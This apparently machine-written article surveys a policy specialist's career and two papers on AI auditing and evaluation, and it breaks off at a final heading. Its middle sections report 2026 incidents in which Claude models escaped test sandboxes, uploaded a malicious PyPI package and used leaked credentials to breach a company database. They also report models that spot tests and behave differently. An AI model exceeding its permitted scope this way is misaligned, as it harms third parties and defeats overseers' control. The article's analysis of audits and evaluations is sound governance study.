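# Clíodhna Ní Ghuidhir's work on AI auditing, regulation and evaluation

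## Career, authorship and basic terms

Clíodhna Ní Ghuidhir is a policy specialist who has worked on the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI), first in the British health system and then at Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests advanced AI models for deceptive behaviour. She co-wrote two papers on how to check such models. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (2023), by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, sets out what auditors should examine, from plans for training a system to the conditions of its release. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (2025), by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, considers how governments, AI companies and outside organisations should divide the work of building tests.

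Governments that want to oversee AI have to settle both matters, and few had settled either in 2023. In *Our Current Policy Positions*, Apollo Research cited the earlier paper as a basis for its view that evaluations belong at every stage of a system's life that affects its risk. Apollo's staff had raised that view in meetings with people at the EU AI Office, the UK's AI Safety Institute and Singapore's media and technology regulator, among others. Apollo did not point to any rule that these bodies adopted as a result, so the paper's influence on law is harder to establish than its influence on Apollo.

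### Evaluations, audits and the bodies that carry them out

An evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards work. The "system" is the model plus anything that shapes its behaviour in use, such as the standing instructions a company places before each user's request. Some evaluations are lists of questions with known answers. Others place the model in a staged situation and record how it behaves. For example, Apollo Research's staff built a demonstration for the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 in which language models under pressure strategically deceived their users, according to the organisation's review of its first year (Apollo Research, 2024).

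Thurnherr and colleagues use "development" to mean creating an evaluation: choosing the risk, turning it into a question that a test can answer, writing the test and setting the criteria for judging the results. Running the test and interpreting the results are separate tasks, which different people may do.

In the 2023 paper, "audit" has a wider meaning than in ordinary speech. An auditor usually compares an organisation's conduct with settled rules. Sharkey and colleagues call this compliance auditing and regard it as the ideal where it is possible. They judged that it was not yet possible in many areas of AI, because the science was young and the standards were still emerging. They therefore also count evaluations, risk assessments, and checks on a developer's security, training plans and internal governance as auditing, so an audit in their sense may not involve a standard for the system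 to pass.

A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside both government and the AI developer that builds or runs evaluations. Apollo and METR, which both test advanced models, are examples. In Apollo's first year, the UK's AI Safety Institute contracted it to develop tests for deception. Apollo also probed OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a model further on their own data, for weaknesses before release. A small organisation was thus working for a government and with a company whose products it might have to judge, which raises questions about independence.

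An AI safety or security institute (AISI) is a public body that studies and tests advanced AI. The UK set up its own in November 2023, according to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026). In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the UK government said it had not left the work to industry because developers' own safety research followed no common standard of quality, and because tests that touch on national security require very sensitive knowledge that, in its view, only governments could use. The institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The OECD says the new name reflects a broader mandate, while the AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* describes the change as a turn towards defence and national security.

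In April 2026 the institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos model and showed that the model could exploit security weaknesses. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, said afterwards that many other countries wanted to learn from the institute's work, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

### From hospital services to NICE

Ní Ghuidhir managed health services before moving into AI policy. Her speaker profile for GIANT Health, a health technology event, describes her as a hospital service manager by background. A biography for the Hamlyn Symposium, a medical robotics conference, adds that she worked in mental health and acute services in the UK and in supply chain operations in South Africa.

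She then joined national programmes for bringing new technology into the National Health Service (NHS). At the time of the GIANT Health profile, she was an innovation strategy and policy manager at the Accelerated Access Collaborative, a group within NHS England that tries to speed up the adoption of promising treatments and devices. She had worked on evaluating technologies in everyday care and on NHS Test Beds, a programme of trials in working health services. She had also led the "alpha", or early prototype stage, of the NHS Innovation Service, a website meant to give inventors and companies a single way into the NHS.

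She then joined the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) to lead programmes on AI policy. NICE advises the NHS on whether treatments and technologies work well enough to justify their cost. By June 2023 she was its principal scientific advisor for AI. She also sat on panels that awarded public funding to AI technologies, and chaired the panels for the later phases of the third round of the NHS AI Award.

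### The AI and Digital Regulations Service

Her main documented project at NICE was the AI and Digital Regulations Service, originally called the multi-agency advisory service. According to her Hamlyn Symposium biography, she led its delivery.

The service was a response to the division of British health regulation among several bodies. A company with software that reads chest scans may need the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) to accept the software as a medical device. If the company wants to study it on patients, the Health Research Authority (HRA) is also involved. NICE may assess whether the product is worth buying, and the Care Quality Commission (CQC) inspects the hospitals and clinics that would use it. Each body published its own guidance. In *The multi-agency advisory service (MAAS)*, NHS England acknowledged that the route through these requirements could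 be complex and that the rules were changing rapidly.

The four bodies agreed to put their guidance in one place, with funding from the NHS AI Lab, a national programme for AI in health care. Their website takes developers through the requirements at each stage, from early design to sale, and directs them to existing sources of help. Some of these are free, such as the HRA's application system for research, and others are paid, such as NICE Scientific Advice. Hospitals and care organisations that want to buy or use AI, which the service calls adopters, have their own pathway. Developers and adopters can also send in individual enquiries. The service gives advice, and each body keeps its own powers of approval.

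The partners opened an early version of the site to developers in August 2022. They expected to add the material for adopters in early 2023, but it went live on 12 June 2023.

NICE published several endorsements with the launch. Haris Shuaib, who leads clinical scientific computing at Guy's and St Thomas' hospitals in London, said adopting AI there had been a "challenging and risky responsibility" and welcomed a common pathway. His remark is good evidence that the problem was real for the people the service was meant to help, but weaker evidence that the service solved it, because he spoke on launch day, before anyone could have measured whether hospitals chose better products or adopted them sooner.

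### Her views in June 2023

Ní Ghuidhir's fullest public statement of her own opinions is an interview in Digital Health News' *Value of regulation continues to rise as AI and health technology booms* (2023), published on the day of the launch. She was promoting a service she had helped to build, but her remarks go beyond promotion.

Doctors and care workers cannot inspect an AI product themselves, and Ní Ghuidhir argued that rules and standards of evidence are "essential in maintaining trust" between them and the companies that make it. She also argued that common standards "create a level playing field", because every developer has to meet the same requirements on safety, effectiveness and fairness. On this view, regulation benefits careful companies because their rivals cannot undercut them by skipping expensive tests.

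She also said the existing rules were hard to follow. Innovators struggled to understand how many regulations applied to their product, how to comply, and when in the product's life each rule became relevant. Adopters, she said, lacked the "clarity and direction" to use AI with confidence, and so could miss important steps or spend their time and money in the wrong places. In the same article, Hatim Abdulhussein, NHS England's clinical lead for the AI and digital workforce, pointed instead to the speed of innovation and the difficulty of deciding how much evidence is enough. The two explanations are compatible but call for different remedies, because a better guide helps a company that cannot find the rules but does little for a regulator who has not yet decided what evidence to require.

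Ní Ghuidhir recognised that the rules were unfinished and likely to change, and gave this as one of the main reasons for building a "living website" that the partners could update as new regulations came in. Part of her job was to help companies plan how they would gather evidence, and she said the work often inspired her. She also saw from it how young the field was, since it could still be "quite tricky" to work out where in a patient's care an AI product would add most value. She expected developers to understand the regulatory limits better within a decade.

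### Apollo Research and the autumn of 2023

Soon afterwards she moved to Apollo Research. In a notice seeking staff to start between September and November 2023, Apollo named her as a recent full-time hire on its new policy team, which had only one other position, a part-time one. The team was meant to support the technical staff by "helping build an adequate AI auditing ecosystem".

After the move, she worked on general-purpose models instead of products with a defined medical use, and on catastrophic risks instead of errors in patient care. Apollo was particularly concerned with deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. NICE and its partners had been explaining existing laws and approval routes, but very little law covered the most advanced AI models.

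That autumn Apollo published two sets of proposals to the UK government. Ní Ghuidhir was on its policy team at about that time, but neither set names an individual author, so the views in them can be attributed only to Apollo.

In *Recommendations for the next stages of the Frontier AI Taskforce*, Apollo Research proposed that the Taskforce, the government team that became the UK's AISI, should grow in stages into a regulator. It would begin as a hub for evaluation work in Britain and abroad, and would fund outside researchers. It would then give technical advice that ministers would be legally required to respond to, as under the Climate Change Act 2008. Later it would review and inspect the riskiest models, and it might eventually license private companies. Apollo argued that governments usually lack the technical knowledge to write good standards and rely on industry for it, whereas the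 Taskforce had both the expertise and the backing of the state.

Apollo also wanted the Taskforce to focus on national security and on failures that could spread through energy or communications networks. Its most contentious suggestion was a confidential process, set up with the AI companies, that would let the Taskforce stop the publication of strategically sensitive information. The UK built a public body with technical expertise, but the OECD describes its work as research, model evaluation and international coordination, which is well short of the licensing authority Apollo had in mind.

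The other set, Apollo Research's *The UK AI Safety Summit*, dealt with the international meeting that November. Apollo hoped that governments would commit to exploring a shared classification of AI risks, a clear allocation of responsibilities among developers, evaluators and others, and cooperation on enforcement. Apollo argued that enforcement was needed to assure conscientious companies that rivals who took shortcuts would not out-compete them. Ní Ghuidhir had said something similar about a level playing field in June, but the argument is common, so the similarity does not show that she wrote the post.

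Apollo also proposed expert discussions on risk assessment before training and on staged release, in which a developer gradually widens access to a system. It acknowledged that every "speed bump" that prevents harm may also delay a benefit. Another proposed session covered using the amount of computation used in training to identify the systems that need the closest oversight. Apollo warned against relying too heavily on that measure, because better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a given level of performance, and some dangerous models would be missed.

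### Who wrote the two papers

The 2023 paper has eight authors, all at Apollo. According to its contributions statement, Lee Sharkey, then Apollo's chief science officer, conceived it, drafted every section, made the initial figure designs and did the final editing. Ní Ghuidhir contributed "substantial editing throughout". She also discussed the conceptual sections with two colleagues, and with two others gave feedback on the content and helped with the figures. She has more entries in the statement than anyone except Sharkey, which fits her place as second author, but the framework originated with Sharkey.

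Her part in the 2025 paper is less clear, because the authorship note describes only some of the fifteen authors' contributions. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published the paper in January 2025. Lara Thurnherr and Robert Trager led the work and contributed equally. Trager co-directs the Oxford initiative and is international governance lead at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation where Thurnherr had recently been a summer fellow. The paper grew out of a workshop to which Merlin Stein, a doctoral researcher at Oxford, was a core contributor.

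The many other authors include a member of the UK's AISI, an engineer who had worked on evaluations at OpenAI, and the founding director of an AI safety institute in Beijing. Thurnherr and colleagues state that authorship "does not imply agreement with every point". Ní Ghuidhir's name on the paper therefore shows that she took part in the project, but not which of its recommendations she would defend.

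The paper lists her as a Senior Policy Advisor at Apollo Research. Her name was missing from its *Team* page in January 2026 and from the longer staff list on its *About* page that July. No public document appears to give the date she left or name a later post.

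## The 2023 framework: what auditors should check and why

The regulations service that Ní Ghuidhir led at NICE followed a product forwards, from early design to sale. Sharkey and colleagues instead start from the effects that an AI system has on the world and work back through their causes, looking for places where an auditor could notice trouble before any damage occurs. The framework is "causal" because it traces this chain of causes. The word does not refer to causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates how much one thing changes another, and the framework does not measure how much each cause contributes. It covers only extreme risks from the most advanced general-purpose systems, leaving aside bias and narrow uses such as autonomous weapons.

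### The chain of causes

Suppose an AI system breaks into a company's computers and steals data. The theft is the effect, and its nearest cause is the system's behaviour, which includes both what it did and the circumstances in which it did it, such as the wording of the request. To behave that way, the system needed a connection to the company's network. This connection is an example of what the authors call available affordances, the resources and opportunities a system has for influencing the world.

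The system also needed the skill to break in and a tendency to use that skill in this situation. The framework's terms for these are capability and propensity. Its example is GPT-3.5, which usually refused to produce abusive text but could do so, as users discovered when they "jailbroke" it, or tricked it out of refusing.

Capabilities and propensities depend on the system's mechanistic structure, which is the set of algorithms it runs internally. Learning produces that structure, and what a system learns depends on its training data and on the amount and efficiency of the computation used. The developer's decisions about how to train the system, how to guard it, and who can use it come next in the chain. Governance comes last, and covers the developer's internal organisation and incentives as well as the laws and norms around it.

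The authors apply all this to systems as well as models, because the same model can be safe in one system and dangerous in another. For instance, a model with no hacking skill may learn some while it runs if its standing instructions include the manual for a hacking tool. The authors therefore want a fresh audit when a developer changes these instructions or a retrieval database, a store of documents in which the system can look things up. They do not say how large a change must be to require one, which matters because a company can edit the instructions in minutes.

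### Three kinds of capability

What a system can do depends on its affordances, so the framework divides capabilities into three sets. Absolute capabilities are everything the system could do given any hypothetical affordances. Contextual capabilities are what it can do with its current affordances. Reachable capabilities are the contextual ones plus anything it could do with further affordances that it can obtain from its current situation.

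In the framework's example, a model such as GPT-4 may be unable to add two six-digit numbers, but if it can browse the web, it can use an online calculator. Addition is then outside its contextual capabilities but within its reachable ones.

If the developer removes the browser, addition is no longer a reachable capability. It remains an absolute capability, because the model could still use a calculator if somebody supplied one. If the developer builds a calculator into the system, addition becomes a contextual capability, and the absolute set is again unchanged. A model saved on a disk that nobody is running has no contextual or reachable capabilities, though its absolute capabilities are intact. Further training on a fixed body of text may greatly expand the absolute set while barely changing the other two, since the model can only predict the text in front of it during such training.

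The reachable set also includes what a system could get by persuasion. One example is a very capable system whose only outside contact is a terminal for talking to researchers. Its contextual capabilities are small, but it might persuade the researchers to give it internet access. Confinement therefore protects less well against a more capable system.

The categories can overlap. A web-browsing plugin usually brings both a connection, which is an affordance, and written instructions for using it. According to the 2023 framework, such instructions can alter absolute capabilities. A single product update may therefore enlarge all three sets.

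### Why affordances matter more than the release date

Earlier proposals for auditing AI relied on the distinction between training a model and deploying it. Sharkey and colleagues think this distinction matters only because it roughly tracks affordances, and they give cases where it doesn't. In online training, a system learns from interactions, possibly with real people, so it can affect the world before its release. Someone may steal a model its developer never meant to release. After release, new tools, more users or looser restrictions can make the same model more dangerous.

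One of their main recommendations is therefore that any proposal to expand a system's affordances should be audited through a risk assessment, scenario planning and evaluations. The audit should be more demanding for systems with greater absolute capabilities and for larger new affordances.

A series of accidents in 2026 shows how much can depend on one affordance, in this case internet access. In September Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. Each began as a "capture the flag" exercise, built by the same outside company, in which a model must break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

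In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 needed an email address and looked for ways to pay for the phone number required to register one. When that failed, it found a free disposable email service. It then opened an account at PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software, and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed the package, and Claude used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude's absolute capabilities did not change during this episode, but the open connection immediately enlarged its contextual capabilities. Access to the database was among its reachable capabilities, because each thing it obtained gave it access to the next.

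Propensities also mattered, because other models with the same open connection behaved differently. An internal research model of similar ability stopped its attack once it concluded that its surroundings were real, although it carried on in most of Anthropic's reruns. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company and attacked anyway, but it attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models.

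The authors' vocabulary fits these incidents well, but their recommendation to audit proposed changes to affordances doesn't cover them, because nobody had proposed connecting these models to the internet. Their framework leaves such accidents to security audits, which cover affordances a system gains unintentionally. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. Nobody knows whether an auditor would have spotted the fault. Anthropic's own first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four incidents.

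Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a different kind of accident at the UK's AISI. The institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test, and the model took unauthorised actions online. Because the institute had chosen to grant this affordance, an auditor would at least have had a decision to review.

In all these cases the testing itself created the danger. Sharkey and colleagues had warned of this in 2023, comparing some evaluations to "gain-of-function" research, in which biologists make a pathogen more dangerous to study it. They proposed risk assessments before the riskiest experiments, certification for the people who run them, and limits on who may learn the results. They wanted these rules to apply only to models considerably larger than those of 2023, to avoid holding back a young field.

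OpenAI also had an accident that summer, when an unreleased model reached external systems during internal cyber testing. The company then paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), which reported both events. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out new controls. Training now takes place without live internet access, and work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also halt a research job's output within 35 seconds.

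OpenAI was restricting affordances during research, well before release was in question, as its own rules already allowed. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the "Critical" level of capability, whether or not the company plans to deploy it. These restrictions resemble the 2023 recommendations, but the resemblance does not show that the paper influenced OpenAI.

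### Compute as a guide to capability

If auditing should grow with capability, regulators need a way to judge a system's capability before it exists. Sharkey and colleagues prefer effective compute to the more obvious measure, which is the amount of computation, or "compute", used in training. Effective compute is that amount multiplied by how efficiently the developer uses it. If better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given level of performance, the same amount of computation provides twice the effective compute.

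The framework acknowledges, however, that effective compute is too hard to measure to serve as a legal threshold. Regulators can count raw computation, but it does not predict when a particular ability will appear. The framework cites one method of further training that greatly improved a model's performance using 0.1% to 1% of the original computation. It suggests increasing the size of systems in small steps, so that a developer tests a slightly smaller system before anyone approves a larger one.

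Later figures from Anthropic support Apollo's caution. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the LessWrong forum, backslashN (2026) took this as bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters, since smaller clusters might soon be enough. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the figure covers only "most" of the year's models, so the largest may have used more. Even if they did, a threshold at that level would still miss some very capable models, the weakness Apollo pointed out in 2023.

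Sharkey and colleagues also noted that there was no agreed measure of algorithmic progress. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has since proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model compresses text after the first stage of its training. Each company would stay within a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough to meet a set milestone. Pretraining loss reflects both computation and algorithms. But as Kaplan pointed out, it does not depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems, so a limit on loss alone would leave that stage unchecked.

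The authors also want auditors to examine training data and filter out dangerous material. They expect this to give only modest protection, because a system that has learned to make safe chemicals may work out how to make similar dangerous ones.

### What tests of behaviour can miss

An evaluation can show that a system has a dangerous ability, but a clean result does not prove that the ability is absent, because a different prompt or a new tool might bring it out. Evaluators can get a rough upper limit on what prompting alone could achieve by training the model further. Propensities, or what a system tends to do, are even harder to test because they require a representative sample of all the settings the system might encounter, whereas one success in any setting proves a capability.

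Anthropic ran into this problem with the 2026 incidents. Its checks before release had not indicated misconduct this severe. The company had never run a test that both gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and was impossible to solve within the permitted scope. It has now added one, but still regards designing representative tests as an open research problem.

Sharkey and colleagues hoped that interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, would fill the gap. If researchers could see that a model contained no knowledge of dangerous pathogens, they could predict that it would fail to explain how to make a bioweapon, however a user asked. Sharkey and colleagues thought the field was at an early stage in 2023 and told auditors not to overstate what behavioural tests could guarantee in the meantime.

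Interpretability has since become useful to auditors, though in a more limited way. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes training one model to put another's internal activity into words and a second to reconstruct the activity from those words. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed signs that the model was treating a situation as a test without saying so. This matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere. But a description of what is active inside a model at one moment cannot establish that the model lacks an ability altogether, which the 2023 argument requires.

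Researchers at two leading companies have since moved away from seeking the complete account that might supply it. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Smith and seven colleagues described how Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic, towards work likely to help safety within six to eighteen months.

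The gap is more pressing because, as Lindsey points out, monitors that read a model's answers and written reasoning may catch less in future, as newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic already uses interpretability tools to monitor its models, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. The 2023 framework was right about the weakness of behavioural tests, but the hoped-for remedy is still some way off.

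### Five audits and the strongest demands

The 2023 framework divides the checking among five kinds of audit. Some causes fall under more than one kind. For example, restrictions on what a system may do fall under training design audits if they apply during training, and under deployment audits if they apply afterwards.

| Audit | Main causes it covers | What the auditor examines |
|---|---|---|
| System evaluations | Capabilities, propensities, mechanistic structure, learning | What the system can do and tends to do, during and after training |
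| Security | Unintended affordances | Theft, espionage, misuse, escape of the system, plans for emergencies |
| Deployment | Intended affordances | Who gets access, when, and to which functions |
| Training design | Compute, data, affordances during training | Whether a planned training run is safe to start |
| Governance | Institutions and incentives | The developer's structure, records and division of responsibility |

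Their boldest proposal on training design would require developers to register their riskiest training runs in advance and get approval for them. The developer, the auditors and the regulator would each assess the risk, and a publicly accountable institution would make the final decision. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues for a weaker requirement, that developers write structured safety documents before any frontier run of reinforcement learning continues. But a company can write such documents without anyone outside it having the power to refuse approval, and that power is central to the 2023 proposal.

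The 2023 framework recommends deploying models in stages, perhaps starting with trusted evaluators, with an audit before each stage. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, is the extreme case because it is so hard to undo. The framework would forbid it unless an audit had shown that the risks were "sufficiently small". It also states that behavioural tests cannot prove a dangerous ability absent, so the most capable models could hardly pass until interpretability improves, unless regulators accepted weaker evidence.

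The authors also insist that a bad result must have consequences. Without an enforceable plan to pause training or block release, they see "little purpose in doing these evaluations at all", especially as the evaluations themselves carry risks. Some of these plans could be written into the training software, so that a run stops automatically. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments to halt development among the features company policies share, but these are companies' promises about their own conduct, not the enforceable plans the authors wanted.

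Publication controls are probably the most contentious of their proposals. They would require a national security assessment before researchers publish work that advances AI capabilities, because better algorithms give everyone more effective compute, including people with bad intentions. They cite nuclear technology as a precedent, and they doubt that companies would restrain themselves, because publishing brings prestige and attracts talented staff. They do not weigh the benefits of these controls against the harm to university researchers and small companies that learn from open publication.

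That omission is typical of the paper, which explicitly puts safety ahead of cost, political viability and current technical barriers. It also gives no numerical thresholds. Under the framework, auditing should be "proportional" to capabilities and affordances, but the paper doesn't specify when an audit or a halt becomes compulsory, so two regulators could follow it faithfully and reach opposite decisions about the same model.

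They reply that the framework is a "comprehensive menu of options" and a guide to further research. This is a fair defence of a paper from 2023, when the science could not support precise thresholds, but it is hard to reconcile with their statement, in the same passage, that all the proposals "could and should be implemented in practice". A government choosing among the options needs some idea of how burdensome each would be. Approving a few enormous training runs each year would be a very different burden from repeating an audit whenever a company updates a database, and they do not rank the two. The framework is more useful for finding what a law has overlooked, which requires no thresholds. For example, a law that applied only at release would not have covered the test environments in which Claude reached the internet.

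## The 2025 paper: who should develop which evaluations

The 2023 framework lists what auditors should examine, and Thurnherr and colleagues ask who should build the tests. AI companies have much of the necessary expertise and data, and they control access to their own models, but they also profit when the results look good. Public bodies have no product to sell, and some of their staff can see classified information, but their budgets are limited and they tend to move slowly. Third-party evaluators are more flexible, but those that depend on contracts from AI companies have a reason to please them.

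The authors accept that there is a case for making companies pay for evaluations, since they gain most from advanced models. Letting them do the evaluations is riskier, especially if regulators will rely on the results. Companies still held most of the power in late 2026. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), they largely control what gets tested, who does the testing, who pays and what the public learns.

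### Developing, running and interpreting

An organisation that is good at building tests may be a poor choice for running them or interpreting the results. For instance, a university virologist could write questions that an AISI later puts to dozens of models. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024), by Merlin Stein and others, considers who should run tests and judge the results. The 2025 paper adapts its framework to the earlier step of developing the tests.

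In practice the tasks overlap. People who will run a test may want to follow its development closely, and people who interpret a score need to know how the test was built. Developers also have to work out some methods on the model being tested. In manual elicitation, a tester tries one approach after another to bring out an ability the model does not readily show. An approach that works on one model may fail on the next, so the test's developer needs about as much access as the person who runs it. A company that controls access to its model therefore has some control over who can build tests for it.

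### Four approaches

Thurnherr and colleagues compare four arrangements.

| Who builds the evaluation | Stated advantages | Stated disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| An AISI alone | Information security, independence, access to classified information | Needs many resources, does not encourage other evaluation developers |
| An AISI with contractors | Specialised expertise, easier oversight, access to classified information | Needs many resources, costs of coordination |
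| Third parties, with grants from AISIs or AI companies | More developers, replication, freedom to experiment | Less quality control, oversight and public accountability |
| An AI company | High expertise, good value for money | Conflict of interest, less quality control and oversight |

The row on grants covers outside work funded by public bodies and by AI companies, but only a company's grant gives the evaluator a reason to please the company. The authors discuss this dependence elsewhere in the paper but do not list it among the drawbacks of grants.

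Companies could develop evaluations under voluntary commitments or a legal duty. The duty might cover particular tests, or it might require a company to devote part of its budget or computing power to improving the science of evaluation.

### The criteria

The best arrangement depends on the risk and on the method of testing it. Thurnherr and colleagues mention nine criteria in their abstract but list eight in the section that describes them, four about the risk and four about the method.

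Officials should consider how rare expertise in the risk is. Even a simple list of questions about viruses may need a specialist to write it, although a well-funded public body can build this expertise over time. They should also consider whether the work requires classified material, which private organisations find hard to use at scale and cannot use at all in some areas of national security. The authors warn against overestimating this need, because much testing for biological risk concerns abilities that are not secret, such as helping to troubleshoot an experiment.

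If serious harm could come soon and no adequate test exists, that is a reason to choose whoever can develop one fastest. A slower developer may have better incentives, however, and these matter more the more important it is to prevent the harm, because the developer's interests then need to match the public's more closely. Where companies and third parties both have other interests, the authors want government to take a larger part.

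Model access gets the longest discussion of the criteria on method. Some tests suit any model, so a developer can write them without access to the model being tested. Others require much more access. If a company plans to publish a model's weights, anyone will be able to train the model further for harmful purposes, so the people who build the tests must be able to do the same. Weights can also leak, so the authors suggest testing some closed models as if their weights were public.

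Companies are especially wary of giving outsiders access before release, when they want to keep a new model from competitors. The authors suggest compromises, such as letting outsiders work on the company's own servers, and add that governments could require companies to share access.

The remaining criteria on method are cost, technical skill and verifiability, which means how easily a public body can check that a test works before adopting it. Good documentation and successful replication by other researchers make checking easier. Verifiability matters most when a company tests its own products, because it lets officials use the company's expertise without simply trusting the company.

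### The two-step sort and its three cases

Officials apply the criteria in two steps. They first work out who could build the evaluation, which depends on skills, money, access to the model and sometimes security clearance. They then choose the most suitable of these candidates by asking who would produce an effective test fastest and who is independent enough, given how serious the risk is. If a candidate's interests differ from the public's, officials also ask whether a public body would notice if the test did not work, and how long that would take.

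The authors apply this to three examples. One is an evaluation of whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons. Testers attack the model's safeguards with close to white-box access, meaning they can examine its internals. Building this evaluation could require classified information, and a mistake could expose the public to very serious harm. Government weapons specialists can contribute their knowledge without weakening secrecy. The authors conclude that AISIs and other public bodies should develop the evaluation in-house.

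Another example, also about biological weapons, is the risk that a model could help someone use information that is already public. A human-uplift study tests for this by comparing how well people perform a task with and without the model. Its developers need no classified material, and they need extensive access to the model only if the company plans to publish the weights. They do need to know the biology, and few people are skilled at building evaluations of this kind. A model could help an attacker in many ways, and nobody is sure which matter most. The authors recommend that public bodies fund several third parties to work on the problem. Governments might also require AI companies to develop some evaluations, provided that others can verify them.

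The last example is the misuse of models for cyberattacks, tested by black-box methods, in which the tester can only send requests to the model. Expertise exists both inside and outside government, and most of the necessary information is unclassified. The authors repeat their recommendation for the uplift study word for word.

None of the eight criteria covers a developer's ability to build a test that stays contained. Events in 2026 exposed this omission, when Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during exercises built by an outside company. Joint development with contractors, one of the four approaches, is also not the answer in any of the examples, so officials get little guidance on when it would be worth the effort of coordination.

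### How cheap is an uplift study?

The authors assumed that an uplift study would be "relatively low-cost" because it involves no lengthy technical process. Several groups have since run such studies, and their results suggest the assumption holds only for simpler designs.

The largest laboratory trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. About half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading language models. They worked for eight weeks, in 39 sessions of four hours, on tasks like those involved in reconstructing a virus. Of those with language models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others. This difference could easily be due to chance.

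The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to one of its organisers, writing for METR (2026). Even so, it was too small to settle the question. The researchers had planned on success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The organiser argues that money is less of an obstacle than people assume, and that the bigger problem is a shortage of staff who can run such a trial. The organiser says one leading set of biology questions for AI models cost about $0.4 million to develop, and another cost $2.9 million. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) puts more emphasis on the expense. Researchers who work with people have to get ethics approval and recruit and coordinate participants, which makes such studies far slower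 and more costly than a fixed set of questions. A question set is also cheap to reuse on the next model, whereas a new trial needs new participants. The organiser replies that question sets also lose their value quickly, because models now master most of them within months.

Some studies are smaller. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a study of 57 novices who worked at computers instead of laboratory benches, most of them on a single task. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon asked non-experts to write attack plans over one or two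 days. Specialists then graded the plans without knowing who had used the model.

These designs cost less partly because they test an easier question. A written plan does not show whether its author could carry it out, and a trial with ten people can detect only a very large effect.

The cost also affects who should develop uplift studies. The authors relied on it when they judged that the requirements for building one were low, which would let officials choose among many developers. Few third parties could attempt a laboratory trial without a large grant. This strengthens the recommendation to fund them, but it means that there are fewer capable developers than the paper implies.

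Access may also matter more than the authors expected. In the 2025 trial, the models ran without the safety filters that can block dangerous answers, and outsiders would probably need a company's help to run them that way.

Time is a harder problem than money, because companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new frontier models appeared while the laboratory trial was under way. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. For one task, the original analysis had recorded 56 people in the language-model group as requesting the right materials, but only 29 of them went on to use materials and a method that could have worked, partly because the models gave them bad advice. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes,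 so the trial's result may already understate how much a model could help a novice.

In METR's post, the organiser proposes running large trials about twice a year and using quicker tests for each release in between. This depends on companies being able to tighten a model's safeguards after release, so it would not work for models with published weights.

The studies do support the authors' view that several kinds of organisation can do this work. Los Alamos is a public body. Active Site, which ran the 2025 trial, is a third party, and its funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by leading AI companies. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. Amazon built its study with specialists from an outside organisation, Nemesys Insights, an arrangement that fits none of the four approaches neatly. Amazon also reported the unfavourable finding that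 its model gave material help with planning in one of the four weapon categories.

### Criteria without weights

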